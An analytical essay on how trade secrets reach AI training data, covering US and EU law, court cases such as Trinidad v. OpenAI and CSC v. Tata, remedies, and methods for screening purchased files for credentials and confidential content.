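In the best-known incident, Samsung engineers uploaded proprietary source code to ChatGPT in 2023 to check it for errors and make it run better. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Is Your AI Tool Quietly Destroying Your Trade Secrets?* (2026) describes this as a leak of trade secrets. It does not report that OpenAI trained on the code or that ChatGPT repeated it to anyone. Disclosing the code to OpenAI was serious enough for Samsung to ban the tool, but the case is not evidence that a secret entered a model.

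Troutman Pepper Locke also describes a lawsuit about account access, *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*. The company sued a salesperson who had recorded confidential meetings with AI transcription software and could still access the material after losing the job. An employer can close a business account on an employee's last day, but it usually can't close a personal one and may not know that it exists.

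### Leaked files and recordings of staff

Company material can reach a developer even if nobody types it into an AI tool. Suppose the programmer publishes code in a public repository and overlooks a database password in one of the files. A web crawler, a program that copies public pages in bulk, may collect the file before anyone takes it down. Developers build pretraining corpora partly from such copies, and removing the original page does not remove the copy. The company can make the leaked password useless by changing it, but if the file also contains the curing temperatures, the company can't change those, because the coating needs them to cure.

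Developers also collect material from their own staff. GitHub began training on Microsoft employees' Copilot interactions in the year before it announced its new terms in March 2026. It reported that users then accepted the model's suggestions more often in several programming languages, and it planned to add GitHub's own employees. Reuters described a Meta tool that goes beyond what employees send to an assistant by recording their mouse movements and clicks in other software.

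A developer can agree to expose its own secrets in this way, but not the contracts and designs that suppliers and customers sent it in confidence. The same problem could soon reach ordinary offices. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes Computer History, an optional ChatGPT feature that records the apps and websites a person uses. An employee who turned it on at work could expose company information without pasting anything into ChatGPT.

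### Trinidad v. OpenAI

Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, sued OpenAI over methods she said she had developed in ChatGPT. She alleged that OpenAI had turned them into products, including ChatGPT Agent and a study feature. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *Rebecca Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc.*, on January 5, 2026.

Trinidad had sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets owners bring such claims. The Act required her to show that she had taken reasonable measures to keep the methods secret, but her complaint described none. It said that she had developed the methods in ChatGPT, which meant that she had given them to OpenAI herself. The judge applied the rule from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses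 the property right in it.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of what ChatGPT produced. The judge answered that she had to show secrecy as well as ownership. Trinidad also argued that the terms were a coercive contract that should not bind her. The judge found this irrelevant because she had consented to disclose the methods by accepting the terms, whether or not the contract was enforceable.

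IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* calls this the first decision to directly address what happens when someone puts a claimed trade secret into a generative AI service. The decision is a weak basis for a general rule. Trinidad had not claimed to have taken any precautions, so the judge had none to weigh. She was also the supposed owner of the methods, so the case did not test whether an employee can give away an employer's secret. The judge called the idea behind her claims "highly improbable" and noted that courts had dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous.

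A manufacturer with a lawyer would have described its confidentiality agreements, its access controls, and any account setting that kept its chats out of training. The judge might still have ruled against it, but he would have had to explain why those precautions were inadequate. Other district judges are free to disagree with him.

### United States v. Heppner

*United States v. Heppner* concerns attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, not trade secrets. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. The FBI found about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude when it searched his home. His lawyers argued that the privilege kept the government from reading them.

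In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled against Heppner partly because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties.

Law firms now cite the last of these reasons in trade-secret advice. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026), an article from the firm Sheppard Mullin, expects opposing lawyers to use the same reasoning against companies whose employees paste secrets into public tools. They probably will, but the legal tests differ. A court deciding privilege asks whether a particular communication was confidential, while a court deciding whether something is a trade secret asks whether the owner's precautions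 were reasonable as a whole.

The facts about training were also less settled than the ruling suggests. Rakoff relied on the February 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. According to Wheeler, before the change later that year, Anthropic trained on such data only if users had opted in. Rakoff did not discuss Heppner's settings. An employer whose staff had opted out could point to this difference, although the policy's terms on disclosure to third parties would still count against the employer.

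### What can keep a pasted secret protected

The *Monsanto* rule applies to recipients who have no duty of confidentiality, and a contract can create that duty. Ropes & Gray argues that the same information may stay protected in a closed, contractually controlled tool and lose protection in an unrestricted public one. The firm looks for terms that prohibit training, restrict human review, require confidentiality, and let the customer delete data and audit the provider.

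IPWatchdog compares such a business licence to a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure to protect secrecy. It is unclear whether the licence would be enough on its own. A court would probably also ask which employees could use the tool, what the company let them enter and whether it had trained them. An opponent could object that the provider retains some data to check for abuse. That objection seems weak if the provider must keep the data confidential, since a consultant also has to hold a client's papers while working on them.

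The case is harder when an employee uses a personal account, because the provider has made no such promise to the employer. The coating company can still rely on its own precautions, since the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect security, as the National Law Review article acknowledges. If the company limited access to the oven software, had its staff sign confidentiality agreements and prohibited personal AI accounts for work, one programmer breaking the rule does not show that its precautions were unreasonable.

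The same article argues that a well-meaning engineer creates the same legal problem as someone who deliberately takes data. This comparison helps the employer more than the article suggests, because an owner can still sue when an employee steals a secret. Trade-secret law would be of little use if every theft ended the protection, and an unauthorised paste should not damage the owner's rights more than a theft does. The employer's position is much worse if managers knew that staff were pasting source code into personal accounts and did nothing, because the employer itself then failed to protect the code.

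IPWatchdog also warns that employees who accept consumer terms can unknowingly commit their employer to letting a provider train on its data. That is debatable, since a programmer who opens a personal account would not normally have authority to license the company's secrets. But this lack of authority would help the company less than it seems, because the judge in *Trinidad* treated the disclosure as decisive even if the consent was unenforceable. The coating company would do better to argue that it disclosed nothing itself and that the programmer did so against its orders.

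That argument depends on the company having given the orders beforehand. A policy adopted after an employee pastes a secret into an AI tool does not protect that secret. Troutman Pepper Locke says that courts increasingly look at whether a company treated AI tools as a specific risk rather than relying only on a general confidentiality policy. The firm cites no ruling decided on this basis, but a specific rule is easy to write. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026), for example, bars staff from using personal Copilot plans with the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

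Software that blocks uploads to unapproved services gives a court better evidence than a policy alone, and its logs can show when an employee got around it. A ban on all AI tools, like Samsung's, is simpler to state, but IPWatchdog expects employees to evade it because the tools make them so much more productive. In the United States, a very broad ban could break labour law if it discouraged staff from discussing their pay and working conditions.

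A company can also lose trade secret protection for information that no employee pasted into an AI tool. US law does not protect information that others can readily work out by proper means. If a model could reconstruct the curing cycle from patents, textbooks and trade journals, a rival might argue that the cycle no longer qualifies as a trade secret. IPWatchdog knows of no reported decision on this point but thinks courts will probably treat what AI finds in public sources like any other public information. Some would welcome that result because they think information so easy to reconstruct never deserved protection. Under that approach, the coating company would have to show that its temperatures came from its own experiments and that a competitor could not have got them by asking a chatbot.

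## Deciding whether a developer may lawfully train on the material

If the coating company's temperatures are still secret, whether a developer may train on them depends, in the United States, mostly on the Defend Trade Secrets Act. An owner who sues under the Act must prove that the information is a trade secret, and that the supplier owed a duty to keep it secret or someone obtained it by other improper means, such as theft. The owner must also prove that the developer knew or had reason to know of that duty or those means, and that it acquired, used or disclosed the secret without the owner's consent.

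If the owner fails on any of these points, the federal claim normally fails. Other claims may survive, because the U.S. Code leaves state law and other federal remedies in place. An American developer can't avoid the Act by moving the training run to another country, since it covers what U.S. companies do abroad.

### Whether the information is a trade secret

The owner of a trade secret has to say exactly what the secret is. *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), a bulletin on recent rulings from the law firm WilmerHale, describes two software companies that lost on appeal early in 2026 because they had not done so. One had listed 14 secrets in general terms, such as internal deployment guides. The other had described what its booking software did but not how it worked. The coating company would have a better chance if it claimed a particular sequence of temperatures and times for a particular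 resin rather than "our curing know-how".

Trinseo, a chemical manufacturer, claimed ten trade secrets in its process for making polycarbonate, a tough, clear plastic. According to Ramirez (2026) in *Trinseo Europe GmbH v. Kellogg Brown & Root, L.L.C*, the jury accepted only four, including a reactor design and a strategy for controlling the process. It did not accept the product recipes or a catch-all claim to "Negative and Positive Knowledge". An owner that wants to protect its records of failed experiments probably has to identify the experiments.

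*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by another law firm, Beck Reed Riden, cites two law professors on overclaiming in AI disputes. Camilla Hrdy, in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* (2025), and John Villasenor have each pointed out that not everything an AI company keeps confidential is a trade secret. The same is surely true of a coating company. This point helps a developer more in court than when a file arrives, because nobody has had to define the secret when the developer receives the file.

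Information also fails the test if competitors could readily work it out by proper means, which include reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works). AI has made this much easier for software, because it can help people rebuild source code from a finished program. Source code that was safe inside a finished product a few years ago may be readily ascertainable now. Factory processes should stay secret longer, because a cured panel contains no record of the oven's settings, whereas a finished program contains all the instructions a computer follows. A developer that took the settings from the engineer's file can't excuse itself by showing that a rival could have found them through long and costly tests.

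### The supplier's duty, and what a worker may take along

The engineer was entitled to read the curing procedure while working at the coating company, but may not have been entitled to give it to a vendor. The Act's list of improper means includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, so someone who obtained a file honestly at work can still do wrong by passing it on. The list also includes inducing another person to break such a duty, which is a risk for anyone who offers money for old work files.

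The duty does not extend to everything the engineer learned. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gives no ground for limiting workers' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". American law similarly bars courts from using an injunction under the Act to stop someone from taking a new job. Any conditions a court puts on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

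The same paragraph often contains both general skill and trade secrets. An engineer might explain that a thick film can blister when its surface hardens before the solvent escapes, which is ordinary coating knowledge, and then give the exact temperatures and holding times for the company's own resin, which a competent engineer from another firm wouldn't know. Asking whether such an engineer would know a detail is a reasonable working check, but the reviewer needs to know the trade to apply it.

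Employers can also overreach. Allstate sued an insurance worker who had moved to a competitor and sent price comparisons to some Allstate customers, most of them family and friends. A Wisconsin court found that the worker had done nothing beyond an insurance agent's normal work. According to WilmerHale, the court also sanctioned Allstate for suing without a reasonable factual basis.

### What the developer knew

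A developer seldom knows for certain that a file contains someone else's trade secret. The Act also covers a developer that had reason to know, and a dispute over insurance software shows how much evidence can count towards showing reason to know.

Computer Sciences Corporation, or CSC, licensed two programs to the insurer Transamerica. Transamerica could let its contractors, including Tata Consultancy Services, work on the programs "solely for the benefit" of Transamerica. Tata then won a $2.6 billion contract to move Transamerica's policies to its own platform, BaNCS, and hired more than 2,200 of the insurer's employees as part of the deal. One of these hires gave excerpts of CSC's source code and technical manuals to the BaNCS developers, who were trying to work out how CSC's program calculated a rate of return. CSC found out in 2019, when someone mistakenly copied a CSC employee into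 the emails.

In *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Tata Consultancy Services Limited* (Higginson, 2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the finding that Tata knowingly misappropriated CSC's trade secrets. Tata's own manual told staff to get the owner's permission before using outside material, but they never asked CSC, and they forwarded material marked confidential. A manager and a director with authority over the project knew that Tata was not allowed to have the information, and the court attributed their knowledge to the company.

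CSC had written to Tata in June 2018 to object. Tata argued that a competitor's complaint is poor evidence of wrongdoing, but the court held that such a complaint can give actual notice. A developer that gets a letter from the coating company therefore can't ignore it just because the company has an interest in the outcome.

Tata also pointed to reassuring messages from Transamerica, but Transamerica didn't own the secrets and could not consent to this use of them. At most, the messages were relevant to what Tata believed, and the trial judge found them too vague to excuse it. A developer that relies on a data vendor's warranty is in much the same position. The warranty is some evidence that the developer thought the material was lawful to use, but it is not permission from the coating company.

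### Hiring people and paying for files

On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Tata's appeal (Reuters, *US Supreme Court rejects Tata challenge to $168 million award*, 2026). The same day, a federal judge in San Francisco ended a case that xAI had brought over hiring by its rival OpenAI.

Eight xAI employees left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI alleged that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, copied its source code while negotiating job offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. She found "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so", as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the code or built it into anything. Li had not started work at OpenAI; Beck Reed Riden explains that xAI had obtained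 a court order that kept him out of the job, and that OpenAI withdrew its offer.

xAI's revised complaint also failed, this time for good. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. xAI's lawyers had complained that evidence of encouragement would only emerge in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. They had a point, but a plaintiff must describe plausible misconduct before it gets that far.

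Lin's reasoning protects ordinary recruitment, and probably also a vendor that asks a former banker how people usually model a merger. It is much less useful to a developer that pays for the files themselves. xAI could not connect OpenAI to the copied code, but a developer that buys files has asked for them and received them. When OpenAI and Handshake AI sought real documents from contractors' past jobs, OpenAI put the request in its written instructions.

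The owner of such a document would still have to show that the buyer had reason to know about a duty of secrecy. OpenAI could answer that it told contractors to remove confidential material. The owner would reply that anyone who asks contractors for complex work from a previous employer should expect some of it to be confidential, even with those instructions. This reply is persuasive for an internal factory procedure, but much less so for a slide template.

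### Secrets received by mistake, and warnings after training

Sometimes a secret is sent by accident, as when a clerk at the coating company emails the procedure to the wrong address. Under the Act, the recipient commits misappropriation if it uses or discloses the secret without consent and, before "a material change" in its position, knew or had reason to know that it had received a trade secret by accident or mistake.

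The Act doesn't define a material change. A developer that had finished an expensive training run before anyone pointed out the mistake could argue that its position had changed. The owner might answer that the run gives the developer no reason to keep the stored file, which it could easily delete.

This rule does not cover the engineer's submission, because the engineer meant to send it. Under the Act, liability for using or disclosing material from someone who broke a duty of secrecy depends on what the developer knew at the time of each use or disclosure, with no exception for a change of position. If the developer innocently trains on the procedure in March and gets a letter from the coating company in June, it may have done nothing wrong in March, but if it trains its next model on the same file in July, it does so with knowledge. It is less clear whether the developer may keep the first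 model in service, because that depends on whether running a trained model is a further use or disclosure of what it learned.

The letter also affects the coating company, which has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have with reasonable diligence. In February 2026 a Delaware court held that Deloitte had sued too late under the Act. According to WilmerHale, Deloitte's 2018 letter accusing a competitor proved that it had known enough to sue then. Without such a letter, a developer may remain exposed for much longer, since a company has few ways of discovering that a model was trained on its file.

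### The European rules

The directive, which each EU country puts into its own law, leads to similar answers on most of these points. Article 3 allows people to discover a secret independently, or to study and dismantle a product on public sale. Article 4 prohibits unauthorised copying of the owner's documents, and use or disclosure in breach of a confidentiality agreement. It also covers a buyer who ought to have known that the secret came "directly or indirectly" from someone disclosing it unlawfully. A developer therefore can't avoid liability just by getting the engineer's material through one or more vendors.

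Article 5 makes exceptions for freedom of expression, for exposing wrongdoing in the public interest, and for workers who inform their representatives. Another exception protects any "legitimate interest" that EU or national law recognises. A commercial purchase of training data seems unlikely to qualify, though a developer might try to rely on this exception.

The directive also restricts trade in "infringing goods", a category the American Act does not define. These are goods whose design, functioning, production or marketing "significantly benefits" from a misappropriated secret. Making, selling, importing or storing them is itself unlawful if the trader knew or ought to have known that the secret was used unlawfully.

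Whether an AI model counts as goods is debatable. The directive's preamble separately mentions the use of secrets to provide services, which suggests that a chatbot reached over the internet may fall outside the category. A file of model weights that customers download looks more like a product. Even then, the model counts as infringing only if it benefits significantly from the secret. Twelve pages in a vast pretraining corpus would hardly meet that test, but the same pages might if a developer used them to tune a small model for sale to paint manufacturers. The rule could also reach those manufacturers. If one of them cures panels with settings it should have known were stolen, the panels could be infringing goods.

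Under Article 13, a court may let a buyer keep using a secret in return for compensation if the buyer neither knew nor should have known of the unlawful source when it used the secret, stopping would cause the buyer disproportionate harm, and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. The compensation can't exceed what a licence would have cost for the period in question. American courts can also allow future use in return for a royalty, but only in exceptional circumstances that would make an injunction unfair.

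### Whether training is use

The American Act prohibits the use of a secret but doesn't define "use". Training arguably counts, because the developer chose the engineer's file for the know-how in it and ran a process meant to give a model that know-how. The Tata ruling offers some support, since the court treated preparing a bid and developing a rival product as unauthorised uses and did not require CSC's code to appear in the finished product. Training a model on a procedure is quite similar to what Tata's engineers did when they studied CSC's code to see how a calculation worked.

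A developer could answer that the law protects only the secret, not the rest of the document. A model might learn from the coating procedure how engineers lay out instructions but learn nothing about the temperatures, in which case the developer would have used the file without using the secret. The developer could also argue that one file among millions made no difference to the model, so the developer merely possessed the secret. A California appeals court held in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) that possession without use is not misappropriation under state law.

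Whether the training is lawful may well depend on what kind of training it is. If the developer builds a task around the procedure and grades the model's replies against the engineer's spreadsheet, it consults the secret numbers every time it scores an attempt, and it would be hard to argue that it isn't using them. The developer has a better case if a web crawler picked up the file and the developer trained on it once, with no particular interest in coatings.

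In the xAI case, Lin never reached the separate problem of proving use. Beck Reed Riden argues that nobody may be able to show from outside that a stolen file shaped a model, because even the builders can't fully explain how their models work. That is a serious obstacle for a company like xAI, whose secrets concerned how to build AI systems, but a smaller one when the secret is training data, because the developer's records may list the files it trained on. The secret's owner still has to reach discovery to see those records.

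To get that far, owners rely on circumstantial evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang*, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a rival founded by a former WeRide chief executive demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. An expert testified that no one could have developed the technology independently that quickly. In a dispute over design software, the rival product reproduced the original's peculiar bugs. The closest equivalent for a language model would be repeating a typing error from the engineer's spreadsheet. A good answer about curing would prove much less, because the model could have learned it from textbooks. Courts can be strict about such evidence. WilmerHale reports that in February 2026 a New York judge dismissed a case in which the rival's database merely mirrored some of the plaintiff's fields, because this made misappropriation "possible, but not plausible".

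### Whether a model discloses what it can reproduce

A model might be able to output the curing temperatures even though no customer has ever asked for them. The owner would argue that the developer has already disclosed them, much as a publisher discloses a recipe by putting the book on sale before anyone buys a copy. The developer would argue that nobody has learned them yet, so there is only a risk of disclosure. The developer has the better argument if the model runs on its own servers, because it can still block the answer or withdraw the model. Its argument is weaker if it has let the public download the weights, because it can't recall the copies.

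Once a customer receives the correct settings, it is hard to deny that someone has disclosed them. The dispute is then about whether the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the settings came from a breach of duty. The developer may have had no reason to know this before the coating company's letter, but every later answer containing the settings strengthens the company's case.

The model could also destroy the secret. If anyone can get the temperatures by asking a chatbot, a rival could argue that they are now readily ascertainable. Asking a question is not theft or bribery, and the rival may not know where the answer came from. Information can also lose protection without being public. WilmerHale notes that the Seventh Circuit held in one of the software cases that features obvious to a program's users may be readily ascertainable, even if outsiders can't see them.

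The coating company could reply that a model's answer is only a guess until somebody tests it. A rival that gets five different temperatures from five attempts still has to run the oven trials. The company also did not itself put the procedure into the model, whereas Rebecca Trinidad had given her methods to OpenAI. It would be unjust to let a developer misappropriate a secret, spread it through a popular model, and then argue that it is no longer secret. Under the directive, a court must lift an injunction when the information stops being secret, unless the defendant caused this. The American definition has no equivalent wording, though a court would probably be reluctant to reward the developer. An innocent rival has a much better chance of keeping what it learned.

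### What an owner can recover

A successful owner can ask for money, an order to stop, or both. The money can cover what the defendant gained, and American appeals courts disagree about how to measure that. In the Tata case, an expert estimated that Tata had saved $56 million in research and design costs by working from CSC's secrets. The trial judge awarded that sum plus twice as much, $112 million, in exemplary damages, which punish wilful and malicious conduct. CSC's parent company, DXC Technology, reported in *DXC Collects $213,560,494.98 in Landmark IP Theft Case From TCS* (2026) that Tata had paid in full, with interest.

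Higginson upheld the award without requiring proof that CSC had suffered a measurable loss. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, had taken a narrower view in 2023, when it threw out a $285 million award for avoided costs. In that case, an injunction had already stopped the defendant from using the secrets, and they had kept their value. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear Tata's appeal leaves the disagreement unresolved, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026).

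The Fifth Circuit did agree that the trial judge went too far in also banning Tata from using the version of BaNCS it had built with CSC's secrets. A company that pays the full cost of developing a product is in the same position as if it had done the work itself, with a product it owns and can use. The court ordered the trial judge to lift that ban but keep the one on CSC's secrets. By the same logic, an AI developer might pay for the research it avoided and keep its model, unless a court ordered it to delete the model. It would be much harder to lift one ban and keep the other if the model could still reproduce the curing temperatures, because the developer could not keep the model without keeping the secret.

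Damages must also match the secrets that the owner proves. Trinseo's expert had valued all ten of its claimed secrets together, so when the jury accepted only four, it had no basis for deciding what those four were worth. Ramirez upheld the trial judge's decision to cancel more than $75 million in damages. Trinseo kept an injunction against the defendants but received no money. In June 2026, it asked the Supreme Court to review the case.

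The coating company should therefore value its temperatures separately from its cleaning steps and its record of failed settings. A developer whose model learned from millions of files would argue that one procedure accounts for almost none of its revenue, so the company might do better to claim the cost the developer avoided. If finding the same settings through oven trials would have cost $2 million, a court could start from that figure, and exemplary damages could bring the total to $6 million. The developer could not insist on a lower figure merely because the company had once licensed the process cheaply. In a case against Ford in May 2026, the Federal Circuit held that courts may not automatically limit such damages to the price of the parties' past licences, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Circuit Allows Trade-Secret Damages That District Court Rejected* (2026).

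### The coating procedure on three sets of facts

Suppose first that the engineer signs a statement claiming to own the 12-page procedure and to owe nobody any secrecy. The statement helps show what the developer believed, provided nothing else contradicts it, but it doesn't supply the coating company's consent. It is also hard to believe here, since an employer usually owns the procedures its staff write at work, and the vendor recruited this engineer because of that job. The same statement would be far more credible from an independent consultant who had developed the process alone.

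Suppose every page has a "confidential" footer. The footer gives anyone who sees it a reason to ask whether the procedure is a trade secret, and it largely cancels the benefit of the signed statement. It doesn't prove that the procedure is a trade secret, because some companies put the word on almost everything. In both Fifth Circuit cases, people went ahead with material that carried such a mark. Stephen Harper, a retired Dow engineer in the Trinseo case, designed a Chinese plant using "confidential" drawings that a former colleague had kept. If the vendor's software removes the footer before the developer receives the file, the developer may honestly not know about it. But the vendor knows or should know, and a developer that asked the vendor to remove the footers will have trouble explaining why.

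If the engineer instead writes the description from memory, there is no footer and no missing file, but the duty of secrecy still applies. Much depends on what the vendor asked. If it asked why thick films blister, the engineer can answer mostly from ordinary skill, and Lin's reasoning in the xAI case supports the vendor. If it asked for the exact schedule the plant ran, it requested the secret itself. If the engineer was asked only the general question but added the temperatures anyway, the developer probably had no reason to know it was receiving a secret, and the coating company would struggle to prove otherwise. The company might learn of the disclosure only when a model gives its settings to a customer. It could then write to the developer, which could no longer claim not to know after receiving the letter.

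## Screening files for confidential content

The developer has few good options if the coating company's letter arrives after training, so the time to look for secrets is before a file enters a dataset. A careful buyer, whether a vendor or a developer, first asks where the file came from and whether the supplier may share it. Software then scans the file and a person reviews it. If they find confidential or personal details that have to come out, an editor or a tool scrubs the file to remove them. Someone who took no part in those steps audits a sample of the files that passed. The buyer also records why it accepted or rejected each file.

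Software finds most passwords and many names. Nobody has shown that it can find trade secrets, so for a file like the coating procedure, the buyer depends mainly on the supplier's answers and on a reviewer who knows the industry.

### Proof of source and the right to share

The buyer should ask the supplier who made the file, for which employer or client, how the supplier got a copy and which agreements cover it. If someone else owns the file, the buyer also needs that owner's written consent. All this should happen before the supplier uploads anything, because a buyer that takes in a stolen file to check it has already acquired a copy.

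These questions catch an honest supplier who has never thought about an old employment contract. The coating engineer would answer that a former employer owned the procedure, and the buyer could stop there. The questions miss a supplier who lies or misremembers, and they can miss a third party's secret inside a file whose owner agreed to sell it.

### Content that doesn't show on the screen

A scanner can check only what it can open, and office files often contain more than they display. The ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden* (2025), guidance on spreadsheets from the UK's data protection regulator, warns about hidden rows and worksheets, active filters and links that store data from other files. A pivot table, which summarises a larger table, can keep a copy of the underlying data even after someone deletes the worksheet it came from. Even if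 the engineer's spreadsheet shows only average oven settings, it may still contain the settings from every run used to calculate them.

The National Law Review describes a spreadsheet that the Royal Cornwall hospital published with hidden sickness records for 8,100 current and former employees. The hospital learned of the mistake only when someone who had opened the file pointed it out.

Text documents can carry tracked changes, comments, embedded files and metadata such as the author's name. According to the regulator's companion guidance, *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is ‘hidden’* (2025), Microsoft's Document Inspector finds many of these but misses white text on a white background. Converting a spreadsheet to CSV, a plain-text format, exposes hidden cells, but it handles one worksheet at a time and drops the formulas. Losing the formulas is serious when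 screening for trade secrets, because the formula that calculates oven time from film thickness may be worth more than any number in the table. The buyer should therefore scan both the original spreadsheet and the CSV.

A code repository's history keeps the old versions of each file, so a password remains there after a programmer deletes it from the current version.

The source files that the preprint server arXiv publishes with scientific papers give some idea of how often people overlook hidden content. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined all 2.7 million submissions with such files and found hidden information in 88%. Much of it was only stray comments or unused files, but some submissions included private keys or a complete version history. Existing cleaning tools did not remove this material reliably. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) had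 already found weak cleaning in 65% of the PDF files that agencies had tried to sanitise before publication.

### How scanners find passwords and keys

Many online services issue access keys in a fixed format, such as a set prefix followed by a set number of characters. A scanner searches for each known format. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists formats for particular companies' keys and for general types such as private encryption keys.

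Scanners also measure how random a string looks, often using Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A 20-character key with no repeated characters scores 4.3 bits per character, while "password" scores 2.75. A scanner that flags only high scores misses passwords made of ordinary words and also flags harmless strings, such as checksums for verifying files.

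A scanner may be able to check with the issuing service whether a key still works. GitHub offers this for some keys but not for passwords. It can also alert the service, which can then cancel the key, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning*. A buyer should not test a password by logging in, since that would mean entering someone else's system. Even a key that no longer works is a warning sign, because it suggests that the file came from inside a company.

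Pattern scanners do badly at finding credentials written in ordinary sentences. In *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) planted invented snippets, 50 of them containing credentials, among comments from scientific papers. The scanner TruffleHog found four of the 50. Of the 25 language models they tested, 22 found at least 45, though some also raised many false alarms. TruffleHog's makers designed it for code repositories, not prose, but a buyer of emails and chat archives will encounter many credentials written in prose.

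*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports more favourable results for combining a pattern scanner with a language model. The model checked strings the scanner had flagged and reached an F1 score of 0.985. F1 combines recall, the share of real cases a tool finds, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Because all 3,000 test strings came from the scanner, the score excludes any credentials the scanner missed. A buyer would do better to have a language model read the whole file.

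### How models find names and identifiers

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that labels personal details in text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each token is to belong to each of eight categories. It then chooses the most plausible labels for the whole sequence, so that it marks a full name rather than half of one. The categories include names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. The category labelled "secret" covers passwords and access keys, not trade secrets.

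The filter's recall was 98% on a large test of invented personal data and 96.5% on credentials in code, where a quarter of the tokens it flagged were false positives. The filter relies heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase just before the number identified it, but only 32% when the number stood alone. In another test, recall fell as the distance between the explanation and the number grew. The filter may therefore miss numbers in spreadsheets, where the only explanation may be a column heading hundreds of rows above.

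Results also vary with the kind of document. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same model on 32 datasets. Recall fell to 49% on English financial text, where the filter missed details such as employers' names in running prose. On medical text, recall was 82%, but two-thirds of the flags were wrong. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because Uppala counted a detection only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, a stricter rule than OpenAI used for its main figures.

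A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the choice of labels. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) reports that one detector found 95% of driving-licence numbers under the paper's own labels and 60% under the dataset's original ones. A buyer should therefore test a tool on a few hundred of its own files before trusting a published figure.

### Why scanners miss business secrets

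Suppose a company's coating procedure includes the line "Hold the panel at 165 °C for 20 minutes." The line has no special format, doesn't look random and contains no names. Whether it is a trade secret depends on facts outside the file, such as whether competitors know the setting and whether the company protected it.

A secret can also be spread over thousands of records. In *Customer data for AI use*, a post on a technology-law site, Brown (2026) imagines a manufacturer that gives an AI provider twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports and troubleshooting guides. The provider removes employees' names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, but a competitor could still learn from the records which vibration readings, temperatures and repair histories together warn of a breakdown three weeks ahead. That could help the competitor far more than knowing when one machine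 failed.

The anonymised records together still contain that pattern, but no single record does, so a scanner that checks files one at a time has nothing to flag. Even the manufacturer's way of sorting failures into types may reflect years of experience. Brown uses the term "knowledge leak" for what happens when competitors benefit from what a shared model has learned without seeing any documents. The example is hypothetical, and Brown doesn't cite a real case. But it shows a gap in any agreement that, like the Spirit Airlines terms, concentrates on removing identities.

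No published study appears to measure how well any tool detects trade secrets. The closest is *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026), whose test set included 100 invented "confidential" documents. That category covers military orders and classified reports as well as internal company papers. Search patterns caught none of the 100. A model that Dobrovolskyi fine-tuned for the task labelled them all correctly, but more than half of its training examples were also invented. A second test used public documents, none of them confidential, because no public collection of confidential files exists.

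General-purpose models from 2025 labelled between 61 and 100 of the confidential documents correctly. They also wrongly flagged between 22% and 63% of the safe ones, some of which Dobrovolskyi had deliberately made hard to judge. Newer models may well do better. Every model read only the first 6,000 characters of a document, about two pages, so it would miss the coating company's temperatures if they were on page nine.

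Other recent tests measure something different. *CI-Work* (2026) examines whether AI agents disclose sensitive business information while doing office tasks. *ASIRF* (2026) tests redaction that adapts to context, partly on documents from fictional organisations such as an Interstellar Immigration Bureau. A proper test of screening would need real secrets and their owners' judgement of which files contain them. A company could run this test on its own archive and publish only the error rates.

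### Human review

Reviewers should see the original file, including its footers and comments, and should know the trade well enough to tell ordinary skill from settings specific to one company. They can also notice a customer's name in a drawing or a remark that a test result must stay in the building, and can send anything that looks dangerous to a specialist.

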